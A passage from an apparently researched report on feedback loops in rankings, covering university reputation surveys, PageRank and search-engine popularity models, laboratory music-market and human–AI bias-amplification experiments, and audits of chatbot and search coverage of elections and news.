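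Stake and Alexeev illustrate the consequence with two imaginary magazines. One ranks law schools only by how many graduates have jobs. The other gives jobs a weight of 10% and divides the remaining 90% among the schools' reputations with applicants, lawyers and professors. At first the second ranking contains far more information. If it becomes so popular that all three groups base their opinions on it, the two rankings contain exactly the same information. The second still looks more reliable and changes less from year to year, and changing its weights would not fix the problem.

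### The case for keeping the survey

Robert Morse, who ran the *U.S. News* college rankings, defended the magazine's survey of college leaders to Inside Higher Ed. He said stable reputations were no surprise because colleges themselves say they change slowly. He added that the colleges with the best reputations also have the best graduation, retention and admissions data, and that the survey therefore measures something valuable. Bastedo replied that "rankings and reputation are becoming the same thing". Morse's first point is fair, since a stable score may be correct. His second is inconclusive, because reputation scores would match the other data whether college leaders were well informed or had taken their opinions from the ranking.

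The survey counted for 25% of the college ranking at the time. It counts for 20% in the 2027 edition, published on 22 September 2026 (Pepperdine Graphic, *Pepperdine Improves Four Spots in 2027 College Rankings*). Presidents, provosts and deans still rate other institutions from 1 to 5, but fewer of them reply. The response rate was 68% in 1989, 48% in 2009 and 30.8% in 2023 (Kelchen, 2023, *Making Sense of Changes to the U.S. News Rankings Methodology*). Some who do reply may not give their real opinion. Newspapers obtained the completed forms of several university leaders, and Bowman and Bastedo say these leaders appeared to have tailored their ratings to help their own institutions.

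Bowman and Bastedo suspect that publishers keep reputation surveys partly because they make the results stable and leave famous universities near the top, where readers expect them. In 1999, a seemingly small change of formula moved the California Institute of Technology from ninth place to first, and *U.S. News* returned to its earlier method the next year after a backlash. The 2027 edition also brought "significant methodology changes", and CBS News' *MIT takes top spot in U.S. News college rankings* reports that it ended Princeton's 15 years in first place. A new formula can change a college's rank even if the college hasn't changed. If the reputations of such colleges move with their new ranks in the next survey, that would be better evidence of the outward link than the THES data could provide.

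## Web search and the links it counts as votes

A search engine can estimate which web pages people think are important without asking anyone, because a link from one page to another suggests that its author found the other page worth visiting. Google built its first ranking method, PageRank, on this idea. Larry Page, Sergey Brin and two colleagues described it in 1998 in *The PageRank Citation Ranking*. They accepted that a page's importance is subjective and depends on the reader's interests, knowledge and attitudes, but thought that a computer could still measure objectively how much attention people give to each page.

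### How PageRank turns links into a score

PageRank does more than count links. A link from an important page is worth more than a link from an obscure one, and a page with many links on it gives less weight to each. Cho and Roy (2004), in *Impact Of Search Engines On Page Popularity*, write the score of a page *p* as

PR(p) = d + (1 − d)[PR(p₁)/c₁ + … + PR(pₘ)/cₘ]

Here *p*₁ to *p*ₘ are the pages that link to *p*, and *c*₁ to *c*ₘ are the numbers of links on each of those pages. The formula describes an imaginary surfer who clicks on links at random and sometimes gets distracted and jumps to a random page. The probability of a jump is *d*, and a page's score is proportional to how often the surfer would land on it. (Many descriptions use *d* for the opposite probability, that the surfer keeps clicking, and set it to 0.85. In the notation used here, that makes *d* equal to 0.15.)

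Take a web of three pages. A links to B and C, B links to C, and C links to A. Then

PR(A) = 0.15 + 0.85 × PR(C)

PR(B) = 0.15 + 0.85 × PR(A)/2

PR(C) = 0.15 + 0.85 × [PR(A)/2 + PR(B)]

Each score depends on the others, but a computer can solve the equations by setting every score to 1 and recalculating them all until they stop changing. They settle at 1.16 for A, 0.64 for B and 1.19 for C. A and B have one incoming link each, but A scores almost twice as much because its link comes from C, the highest-scoring page, which links only to A.

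### How a high rank brings more links

*The egalitarian effect of search engines* (Fortunato, Menczer and colleagues, 2006) describes how such a ranking could reinforce itself. Someone writing a new page searches for related ones, finds a popular page near the top of the results and links to it. The popular page now has one more link, so it ranks higher still. In the example, suppose someone writing a new page, D, finds C at the top of the results and links to it.

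| Page | Links to | Score before D | Score after D links to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B and C | 1.16 | 1.49 |
| B | C | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| C | A | 1.19 | 1.58 |
| D | C | – | 0.15 |

C's score was 1.85 times B's and is now 2.01 times B's. D has the lowest possible score because nobody has linked to it yet, and its author may have trouble attracting people who would link to it.

The return link of this loop needs no survey, because the search engine collects new links the next time it copies the web. The outward link is less like the one in newspapers or university rankings, because D's author may simply never have come across B, rather than having raised her opinion of C after seeing its rank.

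### Cho and Roy's prediction

Cho and Roy wanted to know how much this process delays a good new page. They first checked where new links were going. They downloaded 154 websites twice, seven months apart, and compared how many links pointed to each of the 7.8 million pages that appeared in both copies. The 20% of pages with the most links at the start gained more than 70% of the new links, while the bottom 60% gained almost none.

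Search engines may not have caused this, because people who find pages only by following links would also find popular pages more often. Cho and Roy could not switch off search engines to see what would happen, so they compared two mathematical models.

In both models, a page's popularity is the share of web users who like it, and its quality is the probability that someone who visits it will like it. Popularity is therefore quality multiplied by the share of users who have visited the page. Quality is fixed, so ranking a page higher doesn't make visitors any more likely to like it. Search affects popularity only by changing which pages people see. In Pagan and colleagues' terms, this is closer to an ML model feedback loop, which skews the data, than to a loop that changes people's minds.

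In the random-surfer model, people discover pages only by following links, and the number of visits to a page is proportional to its popularity. In the search-dominant model, people visit only the pages that a search engine returns. Cho and Roy assume that everybody uses the same search engine and that it always returns the same pages in the same order, with the most popular first. (Google already used more than 100 factors, but they regarded PageRank as the core of its method.)

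To work out how many visits a page would get from search, they combined two measurements:

- In the logs of AltaVista, an early search engine, clicks on a result were proportional to its position raised to the power −3/2. The fourth result would get an eighth as many clicks as the first.
- In a copy of about 100 million web pages, a page's position in the overall order was proportional to its PageRank, also raised to the power −3/2.

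Combining the two relationships makes visits proportional to popularity raised to the power 9/4. A page that 90% of users like then gets 140 times as many visits as a page that 10% like. Under random surfing it would get only 9 times as many.

Cho and Roy then followed a page of the highest quality, which one user in 100 million liked at the start, with total visits to all pages the same in both models. Nearly everyone liked the page within 25 units of time under random surfing, but only after 1,650 under search, about 66 times as long. From this, they predicted that a new page needs 60 times longer to become popular when search engines dominate.

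The prediction depends heavily on how popular the page is at first. If one user in 10 million liked it at first and everything else stayed the same, the equations give about 93 units of time under search and 21 under random surfing, so the delay shrinks from a factor of 66 to between four and five. If one user in 200,000 liked it at first, search would be faster. This is because search concentrates visits so strongly that a page gets almost none until it reaches a certain level of popularity, and then nearly everyone discovers it at once.

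Cho and Roy also compared the random-surfer model with the growth of Google's own audience from 1998 to 2003. With suitable parameters, the model reproduced the S-shaped curve quite well. They did not similarly test the search-dominant model, on which the 60-fold delay depends.

### What the traffic data showed

In *Topical interests and the mitigation of search engine bias*, Fortunato, Flammini and colleagues (2006) studied how a site's traffic grows with the number of links to it on the real web. Of the 28,164 websites in their data, 26,124 came from a Yahoo service that returned random pages, and the rest were among the busiest sites. Yahoo also estimated how many links from other sites led to each site's main page. The traffic figures came from Alexa, which recorded the sites visited by people who had installed its toolbar.

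If visits to a site are proportional to its number of links raised to some power, the exponent measures how steeply visits rise with links. Fortunato and colleagues repeated Cho and Roy's two measurements and got a lower exponent for search, 1.8, because position in the overall order depended less steeply on PageRank in their data. The exponent for real traffic was much lower than 1.8.

| Model or data | Exponent | Visits to a site with 100 times as many links |
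|---|---|---|
| Random surfing | 1 | 100 times as many |
| Search, with Cho and Roy's measurements | 2.25 | about 32,000 times as many |
| Search, with Fortunato and colleagues' measurements | 1.8 | about 4,000 times as many |
| Real traffic | about 0.8 | about 40 times as many |

The figure of 0.8 fits only part of the range, because traffic levelled off among the sites with the most links. Individual sites also varied widely around the average.

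If every visit is equally likely to produce a new link, the exponent determines whether the loop lets smaller sites gain on larger ones. With an exponent above 1, the largest sites grow by the highest percentage, until a few of them have nearly all the traffic. With an exponent of 0.8, a site with 100 times as many links as another gets only about 40 times as many new ones, so the smaller site slowly gains on it. Cho and Roy's own link counts partly fit an exponent below 1. Pages just below the top fifth gained links faster, in percentage terms, than the top fifth did, but pages in the bottom 60% did not catch up at all.

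### One list for everyone or a different list for each query

Fortunato and colleagues attribute the low exponent to the variety of things people search for. A page about repairing accordions may rank low across the whole web but still be the first result for someone with a broken accordion, because most of the pages ranked above it are about something else.

In their revised model, search engines still rank by PageRank and people still click mainly on the first results, but each query has its own list. Every page has the same probability *h* of appearing in a given list. If *h* is one in a thousand, the 1,000 most popular pages all get about the same number of clicks, because any of them that appears in a list will probably be near the top. Below those 1,000, clicks fall as steeply as they would in a single list. More specific queries have a smaller *h*, so more pages get about the same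 number of clicks.

Real queries may return anywhere from one page to tens of millions, so Fortunato and colleagues simulated 4.5 million searches using the lengths of the result lists from 200,000 AltaVista queries. The simulated traffic matched the real traffic across a 10,000-fold range in the number of links to a site, and both levelled off for the sites with the most links.

The two sides agree that search engines favour popular pages and that people rarely look far down the results. They disagree about whether all pages compete in one list. Cho and Roy had already conceded that a fixed list may be unrealistic for search in general, and suggested applying their model to the pages returned for one query, such as "XML". On that reading, both models could be right. A new introduction to XML has to compete with all the established ones, whereas a page on a rare subject has few rivals. Anyone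 who wants to know which issues or events matter most will probably type something broad, and then the variety of other people's queries does little to help a new page.

The traffic data do not prove that varied queries are the explanation. Alexa counted all visits, including those from bookmarks and email, so its figures don't show how many came from search. Fortunato and colleagues also compared sites of different sizes rather than following new ones as they grew, so they could not check the 60-fold delay directly. Their model works only if a page's chance of matching a query is unrelated to its PageRank. If popular pages match more queries, perhaps because they cover more subjects, search would spread attention less evenly than they calculated.

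Another possible explanation they mention is that people may see little point in linking to a page that anyone can find with a search engine, and may prefer to link to pages that are harder to find. But they also cite earlier research in which search engines led people to visit about 20% more pages than following links alone would have.

Later evidence suggests that the answer depends on the subject. *Quantifying Biases in Online Information Exposure* (Nikolov, Lalmas and colleagues, 2018) analysed a very large set of web traffic and found that search led people to a diverse set of sources, while traffic from social media tended to go to fewer and more popular sites. Among visits to news sites alone, traffic was more concentrated on the most popular sites, and how people had arrived made less difference. News is also the subject on which judgements of importance matter most for this report.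 The data predate the AI answers that search engines now place above their results.

### Mixing unknown pages into the results

If a search engine ranks pages by popularity, it can't easily discover that a new page is good, because hardly anyone visits it. Some researchers had suggested adjusting PageRank for the age of a page. Pandey, Roy and colleagues (2005), in *Shuffling a Stacked Deck*, proposed something simpler, which was to insert a few unknown pages into the results at random. Their team also included Cho. For each query, the search engine would follow three steps:

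1. Set aside all matching pages that no monitored user has visited yet, and shuffle them. (Monitored users are those whose visits the search engine can observe.)
2. Put the remaining pages in order of popularity.
3. Fill the results from the top down. At each position, take the next page from the shuffled pile with probability *r*, and otherwise take the next one from the ordered list.

Pandey and colleagues recommend an *r* of 10%, starting at the first or second position. Starting at the second leaves the top result in place for queries with one obvious answer, such as "Carnegie Mellon", where most people expect the university's home page. With that starting position and enough unknown pages to draw on, about 61% of first pages of ten results would include at least one page that no monitored user had visited.

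They tested the method on a simulated topic with 10,000 pages and 1,000 users, who together made 1,000 visits a day. Pages lasted 18 months on average. Under strict ranking by popularity, most of the best pages remained almost unknown for most of their existence. At an *r* of 20%, nearly all users knew about them for most of that time. An *r* of 10% gave most of the possible improvement in the average quality of the pages people visited. The method still helped in larger and smaller communities and when some people also found pages by following links. It became unnecessary only when the average page had about 1,000 visits a day, because users would then find the good pages anyway.

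The simulation probably exaggerates the benefit for ordinary searches. It has every query about the subject return the same 10,000 pages, which repeats Cho and Roy's disputed assumption on a smaller scale. It also replaces each page that disappears with a new one of equal quality, although Pandey and colleagues acknowledge that many new pages on the web are poor. A spammer could reduce the benefit further by filling the shuffled pile with thousands of pages.

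Pandey and colleagues also tested the idea on real people, with a website of jokes and quotations that attracted 962 volunteers over 45 days. The site randomly assigned each visitor to one of two groups. At any time, both groups could choose from the same 1,000 items and rate them funny, neutral or not funny. The site ranked the items for each group by that group's funny votes. For one group, it also inserted all the items that nobody had viewed, in random order, starting at position 21. Over the last 15 days, the share of "funny" votes was about 60% higher in that group than in the other.

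This small site had a complete loop, because the votes determined the order, and the order influenced which items people saw and voted on next. But each group produced only one ranking, which grew out of its own early votes, so the experiment compared two rankings rather than 962 independent results. Ties were common, and the site broke them in favour of older items, which made it even harder for new ones to rise in the group without insertions. The researchers also left the first 20 positions unchanged and put every unseen item directly below them, so they did not test the 10% mixture they recommend for search engines.

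Random insertion will lead some people who are searching now to click on a poor page they would otherwise not have seen, while the benefit goes mostly to people who search later. Established pages also lose some visits. Pandey and colleagues doubt that most users would notice one untested result in ten, because search results already contain so much noise, but they did not test this on a search engine.

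They also point out that even the owner of the most popular search engine could not run a clean experiment on the whole loop, because every ranking it tried would have lasting effects on the links and visits that later rankings depend on. Researchers therefore have to estimate the loop from measurements of its parts, as Cho and Roy did. Both of their measurements came from real data, and the one for clicks held up well when Fortunato and colleagues repeated it, but together they implied traffic far more concentrated than Alexa recorded. If Fortunato and colleagues are right, the main mistake was to treat a page's position in a ranking of the whole web as its position in the list that a searcher sees. A loop whose steps are all plausible can still be much weaker in the data than in theory if the steps do not connect as the theory assumes.

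## Laboratory experiments that closed the loop

Each group of visitors to Pandey and colleagues' joke website produced only one ranking, so luck could have decided much of the result. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) avoided this problem by running the same small market many times. On its website, 14,341 people, mostly from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked.

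### Eight copies of one music market

The website randomly assigned a fifth of its visitors to an independent group, who saw only the names of the bands and songs. It divided the rest among eight "worlds", where they also saw how many times earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero, and each world had about 700 visitors by the end. A tally of downloads ranked the songs, and no AI system took part. The tally influenced later visitors, which was the outward link, and their downloads changed the tally, which was the return link.

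Salganik and colleagues ran the experiment twice with different visitors. The first time, the songs appeared on a grid in random order, with their download counts beside them. The second time, they appeared in a single column with the most downloaded song at the top, which made the counts harder to ignore.

In both experiments, downloads were more concentrated on a few favourites in all eight worlds than in the independent group. The researchers also measured how much the worlds differed from one another by comparing each song's share of downloads in every pair of worlds and averaging the differences. Chance alone would produce some difference, because a world in the first experiment had only about 830 downloads, or 17 per song. They therefore split the independent group into random halves 1,000 times and compared the halves in the same way. The worlds differed more than the halves did, and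 the gap was larger in the second experiment.

The researchers treated a song's popularity in the independent group as its quality. This popularity corresponds to the uninfluenced score *v* in the simple model, which nobody could observe directly for newspapers or university rankings. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. The top of the chart was more stable than this may suggest. *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (van de Rijt, 2019) reports that the same song was the most popular in seven of the eight worlds in the second experiment.

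The comparison between the two experiments is less reliable than the comparisons within each, because the visitors came from different parts of the teenage site. Women and girls made up 36% of visitors in the first experiment and 74% in the second. The experiments also can't show that the counts changed anyone's taste. Visitors listened to fewer than four songs on average, and half of them listened to one at most. A high count may only have led people to try a song, much as a high search rank brings visitors to a page without making them like it more.

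The outcome became easier to forecast once a market was running. *Predictability in an unpredictable artificial cultural market* (Ormerod and Glass, 2009) gives a rule for identifying the eventual winner early. The rule was imperfect, but it also worked on similar data not used to derive it. Two of the original researchers later repeated the music experiment with 2,930 people of rather different backgrounds and tastes and got similar results.

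### Turning the chart upside down

In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) tested what happens when a ranking is plainly wrong, in an experiment with 12,207 participants. In two worlds, they let the download counts build up and then inverted the chart. The most popular song swapped counts with the least popular, the second with the 47th, and so on. Later visitors saw the false counts, and their downloads changed the chart from there.

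For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the chart as a whole did not stay upside down, partly because the very best songs recovered. *Leading the Herd Astray* also reports that people downloaded fewer songs overall. This was probably because the chart led them to songs they didn't much like.

Van de Rijt reanalysed the same data and emphasised the recovery. The inversion had swapped 24 pairs of songs, and in 20 of them it had put the worse song ahead, judging by the independent group. The false lead shrank in all 20. Among the second half of visitors, the song that had been at the top before the inversion got 75 downloads in one world and 99 in the other, while the song that replaced it got 74 and 58.

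Both accounts can be true. A falsely promoted song may get far more downloads than it otherwise would, but still a smaller share than its displayed count suggests. In the simple model, this happens at any influence strength *a* between 0 and 1. Van de Rijt gives an example with two options, A and B, where only 15% of people would choose A if left alone. By chance, 95% of the first people choose A. If later people go halfway between their own preference and the count (an *a* of 0.5), 55% choose A. The count then shows about 75% for A, so only 45% of the next group choose it, and B catches up. A false lead lasts only if people choose A at least as often as the count shows, which in this model requires an *a* of at least 1.

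He also checked whether the worlds in the original experiments were moving towards the independent group's ranking. The table gives the average correlation between the two rankings across the eight worlds. The last column shows the correlation for a sample of people who chose independently, which is below 1 because of chance.

| Experiment | First half of downloads | Second half of downloads | Independent sample, second half |
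|---|---|---|---|
| Songs in random order | .63 | .78 | .79 |
| Most popular songs first | .57 | .66 | .75 |

Van de Rijt concludes that the correction was nearly complete, which is a fair description of the first experiment. In the second, which is closer to a bestseller list or a news feed, the correction was still incomplete, and in one of the worlds the correlation fell. Rank correlations also don't measure the size of a song's lead. Van de Rijt accepts that social influence made the popular songs more popular than their quality justified, even where it left them in the right order.

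### When a false lead lasts

The music experiments ended before the charts settled, so van de Rijt ran a longer one. He gave 5,068 people seven choices between two options, including two wallpapers, two pieces of music, two fictional presidential candidates and two environmental measures. When people couldn't see what others had chosen, 31% to 41% chose the less popular option, A. He then showed a larger group invented counts in which about 93% of earlier participants had chosen A. The first 100 people to see these counts chose A about half the time, an influence strength of roughly 0.2. In all seven cases, the more popular option, B, eventually overtook A.

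A further group of 550 people could not always see both options. Each new choice depended on two randomly selected predecessors. If one had chosen A and the other B, the participant chose between them. If both had chosen A, the computer recorded another A without asking anyone. Let *p* be A's share of past choices and *q* the probability that someone who sees both options picks A. The probability that the next choice is A is then

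p² + 2p(1 − p)q

This is larger than *p* whenever *q* is above one half. A's lead therefore grows when most of the people who still have a choice pick A, even if the count is 93%. If 31% would choose A on their own, an influence strength of about 0.3 is enough to bring *q* to one half. If people always saw both options, the influence strength would have to reach 1.

Two of the seven choices passed this threshold. Among people who could choose, 55.1% picked the less popular environmental measure and 53.6% the less popular candidate, but fewer and fewer later participants got the chance to pick the less popular option. The candidate result is close enough to 50% that the difference could be due to chance. The design also made lock-in much easier than it would be on most websites, where unpopular options are hard to find but not completely hidden. Van de Rijt concludes that lasting mistakes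 come mostly from limits on what people can see, and much less from an urge to follow the crowd.

In all these experiments, the false lead was a single error at the start. The tally recorded every later choice correctly, so nothing renewed the error. In the simple model, every round adds a new error *e*, and people's own views never remove it completely. Van de Rijt's findings are therefore reassuring about accidents, such as a song's lucky first week, but they provide little evidence about a system that makes the same kind of mistake every time it ranks something.

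### A network that enlarged a slight bias

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments on such systems with 1,401 participants. In the main experiment, 50 people looked at 100 sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and said whether the faces were on average "more sad" or "more happy". The researchers had blended the faces from sad and happy photographs in known proportions, so each set had a correct answer. Exactly half of the sets were more sad.

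The participants answered "more sad" 53.08% of the time, a small but statistically significant bias. Most of the bias came from the first block of trials, where they gave that answer 56.72% of the time, compared with an average of 51.87% in the later blocks.

The researchers then trained a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, on all 5,000 answers. When they tested it on 300 new sets of faces, it classified 65.33% of them as "more sad". The bias had grown from 3 percentage points to 15.

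To find out why, they trained the same network on other labels. The bias in this table is the distance from the correct 50/50 split.

| Labels for training | Bias in the labels | Bias in the network's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 0 points | 1 point |
| Correct answers with a few switched | 3 points | 3 points |
| Participants' answers | 3 points | 15 points |
| Random answers with a slight majority for "more sad" | 3 points | 50 points |

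The last row shows the mechanism most clearly. If the labels are random, the faces don't help predict them, and the network gets the most labels right by always choosing the more common one. It is then right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The participants' answers were correct in only 63% of cases, so they contained a lot of noise, and the network partly defaulted to the more common answer.

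The explanation also suggests that a bias is less likely to grow when the system can give a graded answer, such as a 53% chance that the faces are sad, because it can then reproduce a slight bias without enlarging it. A score from 0 to 10, like the one News Minimalist gives to articles, allows such graded answers. But a homepage has only one top position, and a small bias in the scores could repeatedly decide which story gets it.

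### People who worked with the network

Fifty new participants first did the task alone and answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. They then judged another 300 sets. For each set, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer, and could then change their own. They changed it in about 33% of the cases where the network disagreed, and almost never when it agreed.

More importantly, participants' first answers shifted towards "more sad", although they gave these answers before seeing the network's answers for the same faces. The share of "more sad" first answers rose from 50.72% in the first of six blocks to 61.44% in the last. Participants had learned the network's bias and were applying it to new faces.

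If the network was as biased on these sets as it had been in the test, participants had moved about three quarters of the way towards it by the last block, and about 40% of the way on average over all six blocks. The last-block figure is well above the average weights Bailey and colleagues found for a single piece of advice, but these participants saw the network's answers 300 times.

The system in the simple model adds the same error in every round, but this network multiplied the bias in its training data by about five. If every later network did the same, the loop would add more bias in each round as long as people took on more than a fifth of the network's bias, and the growth would stop only when nearly every answer was "more sad". Glickman and Sharot did not test this projection by training a second network on the answers of people who had worked with the first. They followed the loop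 for only one full turn, from people to a system and back to people.

### Human partners and false labels

To see whether people alone would produce the same growth, the researchers replaced the network with a second group of participants, who saw answers from the first group and then judged new faces. The second group answered "more sad" 54.8% of the time, about as often as the first. Another 50 participants then did the task alongside the second group's answers and showed no significant drift.

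This difference could be explained by the network's answers being more biased than the human ones, but people may also trust an AI system more than a stranger. Glickman and Sharot separated the two causes by misleading some participants about whose answers they were seeing.

| Source of the answers | What participants were told | Changed their answer after a disagreement | Average rise in "more sad" answers |
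|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 33% | 6.4 points |
| Network | Another person | 17% | 3.9 points |
| People | AI | 32% | 2.5 points |
| People | Another person | 11% | 0.9 points (not significant) |

Both causes contributed. The label had most effect on whether participants changed an answer they had just given, which they did about twice as often when they believed the network was an AI. In the third row, participants followed ordinary human answers with a slight bias, and by the last block they answered "more sad" 54.6% of the time, almost exactly as often as the people whose answers they saw. So a label alone can make a small human bias spread, at least on a task where people expect a computer to do well.

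### What an accurate system did

The second task let the researchers control the system's errors exactly. A cloud of 100 dots moved across a screen for one second, and 120 participants estimated what percentage had moved from left to right. They worked with three programs in turn. One always gave the correct percentage, another overestimated it by 25 points on average, and the third made equally large errors in both directions. On each trial, participants gave their own estimate before seeing the program's.

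With the biased program, their estimates were 2.7 points too high on average, compared with 0.6 points when they worked alone. With the accurate program, their average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5. The program with errors in both directions produced no significant bias or improvement. In follow-up experiments, 50 people worked with only one program for longer. The biased program led to an average bias of 5.0 points over five blocks, and the accurate one reduced the error by an average of 3.6 points. Both effects grew from block to block, the bias by about 1 point each time.

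Averaged over the five blocks, participants moved about 20% of the way towards the biased program's estimates, compared with an average of about 40% in the face task. They may have moved less because an overestimate of 25 points is easy to notice. The slow change means that the same process can improve or damage judgement, depending on the system's accuracy.

Participants said the accurate program had influenced them more than the biased one. Glickman and Sharot argue that both actually influenced them equally, so people underestimated the effect of the bias. This is harder to establish than the changes themselves. The researchers measured bias in one case and accuracy in the other, and converted both to common scales to compare them. They found no significant difference, but that does not show that the two effects were the same size.

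### Pictures of financial managers

The researchers prompted Stable Diffusion, a widely used program that makes images from written descriptions, for photographs of a financial manager. Of the 100 images, 85 showed White men. Fifty participants saw these images, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, over 100 trials. Before and after, they chose the person they thought most likely to be a financial manager from six portraits of real people (a man and a woman from each of three racial groups).

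Participants picked the White man 32.4% of the time before seeing the images and 38.2% afterwards. Among 50 other participants, who saw abstract patterns instead, the rate went from 28.4% to 27.3%. A follow-up experiment by the same researchers gave a similar result.

The shift covers about a tenth of the distance between participants' original choices and the share of White men in the images. But the correct share is unclear, because someone who thought White men were the largest of the six groups among financial managers could reasonably have chosen the White man every time. Glickman and Sharot acknowledge that there is no definitive right answer, although they estimate from population data that choosing White men was not the best one. Some participants may also have taken the images as a hint about the answer the researchers expected. The experiment tested only the outward link, from AI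 to people, since nobody used the new choices to train an image generator.

### From songs and faces to importance

None of these experiments asked people how important something was. In the face and dot tasks, the researchers knew the correct answer, so they could call a change an error. When participants did the face task alone, they also lost most of their bias after the first block, so something other than the network could move their answers back towards the truth. Judgements of importance, like taste in songs, have no correct answer. Researchers can compare them only with the judgements of people the system has not influenced, such as the independent group in the music market.

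A false lead could disappear even when the question had no correct answer. In van de Rijt's longer experiment, B overtook A on a visual puzzle with a right answer, but also on wallpaper and music, which were matters of taste. Of the seven choices, the one about environmental measures was probably the closest to a judgement of importance. It was also the only one in which participants who saw the false counts chose A significantly more often over the whole experiment than those who saw no counts (35.5% against 31.0%). With seven comparisons, one such difference could easily be due to chance.

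A better reason to expect less resistance for importance than for music is that importance is harder to check. Listeners who doubt a chart can play the song and find out in a minute whether they like it. But if a reader doubts that a distant drought deserves to be the top story, they can check little except other news, which may come from systems trained on the same material. People have more independent evidence about problems they meet in their own lives, such as rising prices, so they may behave more like the music listeners when judging those.

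These experiments also don't show how long the effects last. Participants in the music market could take part only once, and Glickman and Sharot, who measured their effects within the experiment, say that further research must establish this. If the bias fades within a day, people may have returned to their own views by the time a developer collects the next training data. If daily use keeps renewing it, the share of the bias they adopt could be closer to that in the last block of the face task than to the average. Evidence for that would have to come from records of real use, such as chatbot logs.

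## AI answers and summaries on news, elections and history

Most people see AI answers about the news far less often than participants in the face experiment saw a network's answers, which was 300 times in one session. The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre in Oxford, asked nearly 100,000 people in 48 markets about their news habits in January and February 2026. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports that 10% used a chatbot for news each week, up from 7% the year before, and 1% called chatbots their main source. The growth came mostly from Asia, Africa, Latin America, and southern and eastern Europe. *Publishing trends for 2026* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that use did not change in the UK or the US.

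Social media and video platforms reached 54% of respondents, and adding chatbots raised the total only to 56%, so most people who get news from chatbots must also get it from those platforms. They also often ask chatbots about stories they have already seen elsewhere. The most common use was asking follow-up questions (42%), while 35% asked for current news, which gives the chatbot more influence over which stories they see.

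In the simple model, an influence strength of 0.4 among the 10% of people who use chatbots for news would average 0.04 across the population, enlarging an error by about 4%. The average would be higher if the ratings used for training came mainly from chatbot users, or if the influence were stronger among particular groups. Use is higher among people aged 18 to 24 (17%) and self-described news lovers (18%). Chatbot users are also more likely than non-users to trust AI-generated news (44% compared with 17%).

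Summaries at the top of search results also reach people who never open a chatbot. XYZ's *When chatbots become political advisers* reports that one in five Britons now uses AI to look for political information, and that nearly one in four relies on AI-generated summaries in search engines. caucusai's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* describes a May poll of 1,892 registered US voters, in which 15% planned to get political information from chatbots. caucusai expects a much larger group to see AI summaries through Google.

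The wording of a survey can change such figures. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,499 UK adults taken just after the general election of July 2024. It estimates that as many as 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot to research politics or current affairs before the election. But only 9% of respondents named chatbots when asked where they had got political information over the previous four weeks.

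### Which issues chatbots mention

Geiß, a researcher at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, compared the emphasis that chatbots gave to issues, candidates and parties during Norway's 2025 election campaign with the emphasis in search results and on news websites. When he used conventional queries, the chatbots gave issues and candidates much the same emphasis as the other two sources. The main difference was that the chatbots gave all major parties roughly equal attention, while the news media concentrated on the large ones.

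The answers changed markedly when the query included personal information, such as the user's occupation or ideology. The chatbots emphasised issues and parties specific to that query. A nurse and a farmer who mentioned their jobs when asking what the election was about might therefore get different lists, each a reasonable answer to the question asked.

Geiß also ran a small survey of voters and concluded that chatbots had little impact on the election. Few voters used them, and most who did asked conventional questions, so the answers would have covered roughly the same issues as the news. If so, even a large effect on users would be hard to detect, because they would end up with the same priorities as newspaper readers. Chatbots could then also reinforce the media's priorities without adding errors of their own.

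Search engines had shown a similar pattern. *Algorithmic Agenda Setting*, a study of Google during the 2020 US election, found that topics ranked similarly in search results and in news coverage, although Google weighted some differently. It also found that adding a topic to the query could change the mix of results but in some cases made little difference. People have less reason to tell a search engine about their job or politics than to mention them to a chatbot, so personal details may matter more as people move from searching to chatting.

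### An audit of two elections

For *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026) carried out a larger audit before the 2024 elections to the European Parliament and the US presidency. They built bots that imitated a person typing, clicking and scrolling, and ran them from five European countries and 15 US counties. The bots entered neutral queries, such as "Who should I vote for", into Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo, and the researchers put similar queries to the chatbots ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot. They collected about 4,360 first pages of search results but only 205 chatbot answers.

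In Europe, radical-right parties and politicians came up most often on all four search engines and in ChatGPT's answers. On Yahoo and DuckDuckGo, they had more mentions than all other political families combined. These counts don't measure tone, so a headline warning about a radical-right party would count as a mention of it.

It isn't obvious how often each party should appear. Damião and colleagues compared the results with equal attention for every political family, the previous election, current polls and coverage in popular news outlets. Search results mentioned the radical right more than expected under any of these standards. Chatbot answers were more balanced, though the researchers found some evidence that they over-represented the radical right and the Greens. The Norwegian study illustrates how the choice of standard can reverse the conclusion. Chatbots that give all major parties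 equal attention over-represent the small ones compared with news coverage, but the news coverage is itself unbalanced if the standard is equal attention.

For the US election, the researchers also asked the chatbots directly which issues were important, with queries such as "What issues should I care the most about during American elections?" The chatbots sometimes refused to answer questions about politics, but they always answered questions of this kind. The researchers classified the issues in the answers using surveys of how important Republican and Democratic voters considered each one.

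Google's results strongly favoured issues that mattered more to Republicans, which made up 83% of the classified results. Much of this lean came from the economy, which most voters care about but Republicans care about more. Without the economy, the share was still 62%. The other search engines were fairly balanced. Copilot's answers resembled the results from Bing, Microsoft's search engine. They leaned slightly towards issues much more important to Democrats, but the lean was not statistically significant. ChatGPT mentioned fewer neutral issues.

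The chatbot findings are much less certain than the search findings, because only 77 of the 205 answers concerned the US election. The two are also hard to compare, since the researchers counted mentions in the full text of chatbot answers but only in the headlines and web addresses of search results. Still, the differences between Google and Bing suggest that two people who type the same question about what matters can get different answers depending on which search engine they use.

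### Fewer outlets behind the answers

A chatbot that searches the web selects which publishers' stories a reader sees. Minici, Consonni and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure*, compared three models with Google News. Every evening for seven days in May 2025, they asked each system for the latest news on 24 topics, from the Gaza war to sea-level rise. They told the models to return ten articles with links, then counted the different websites.

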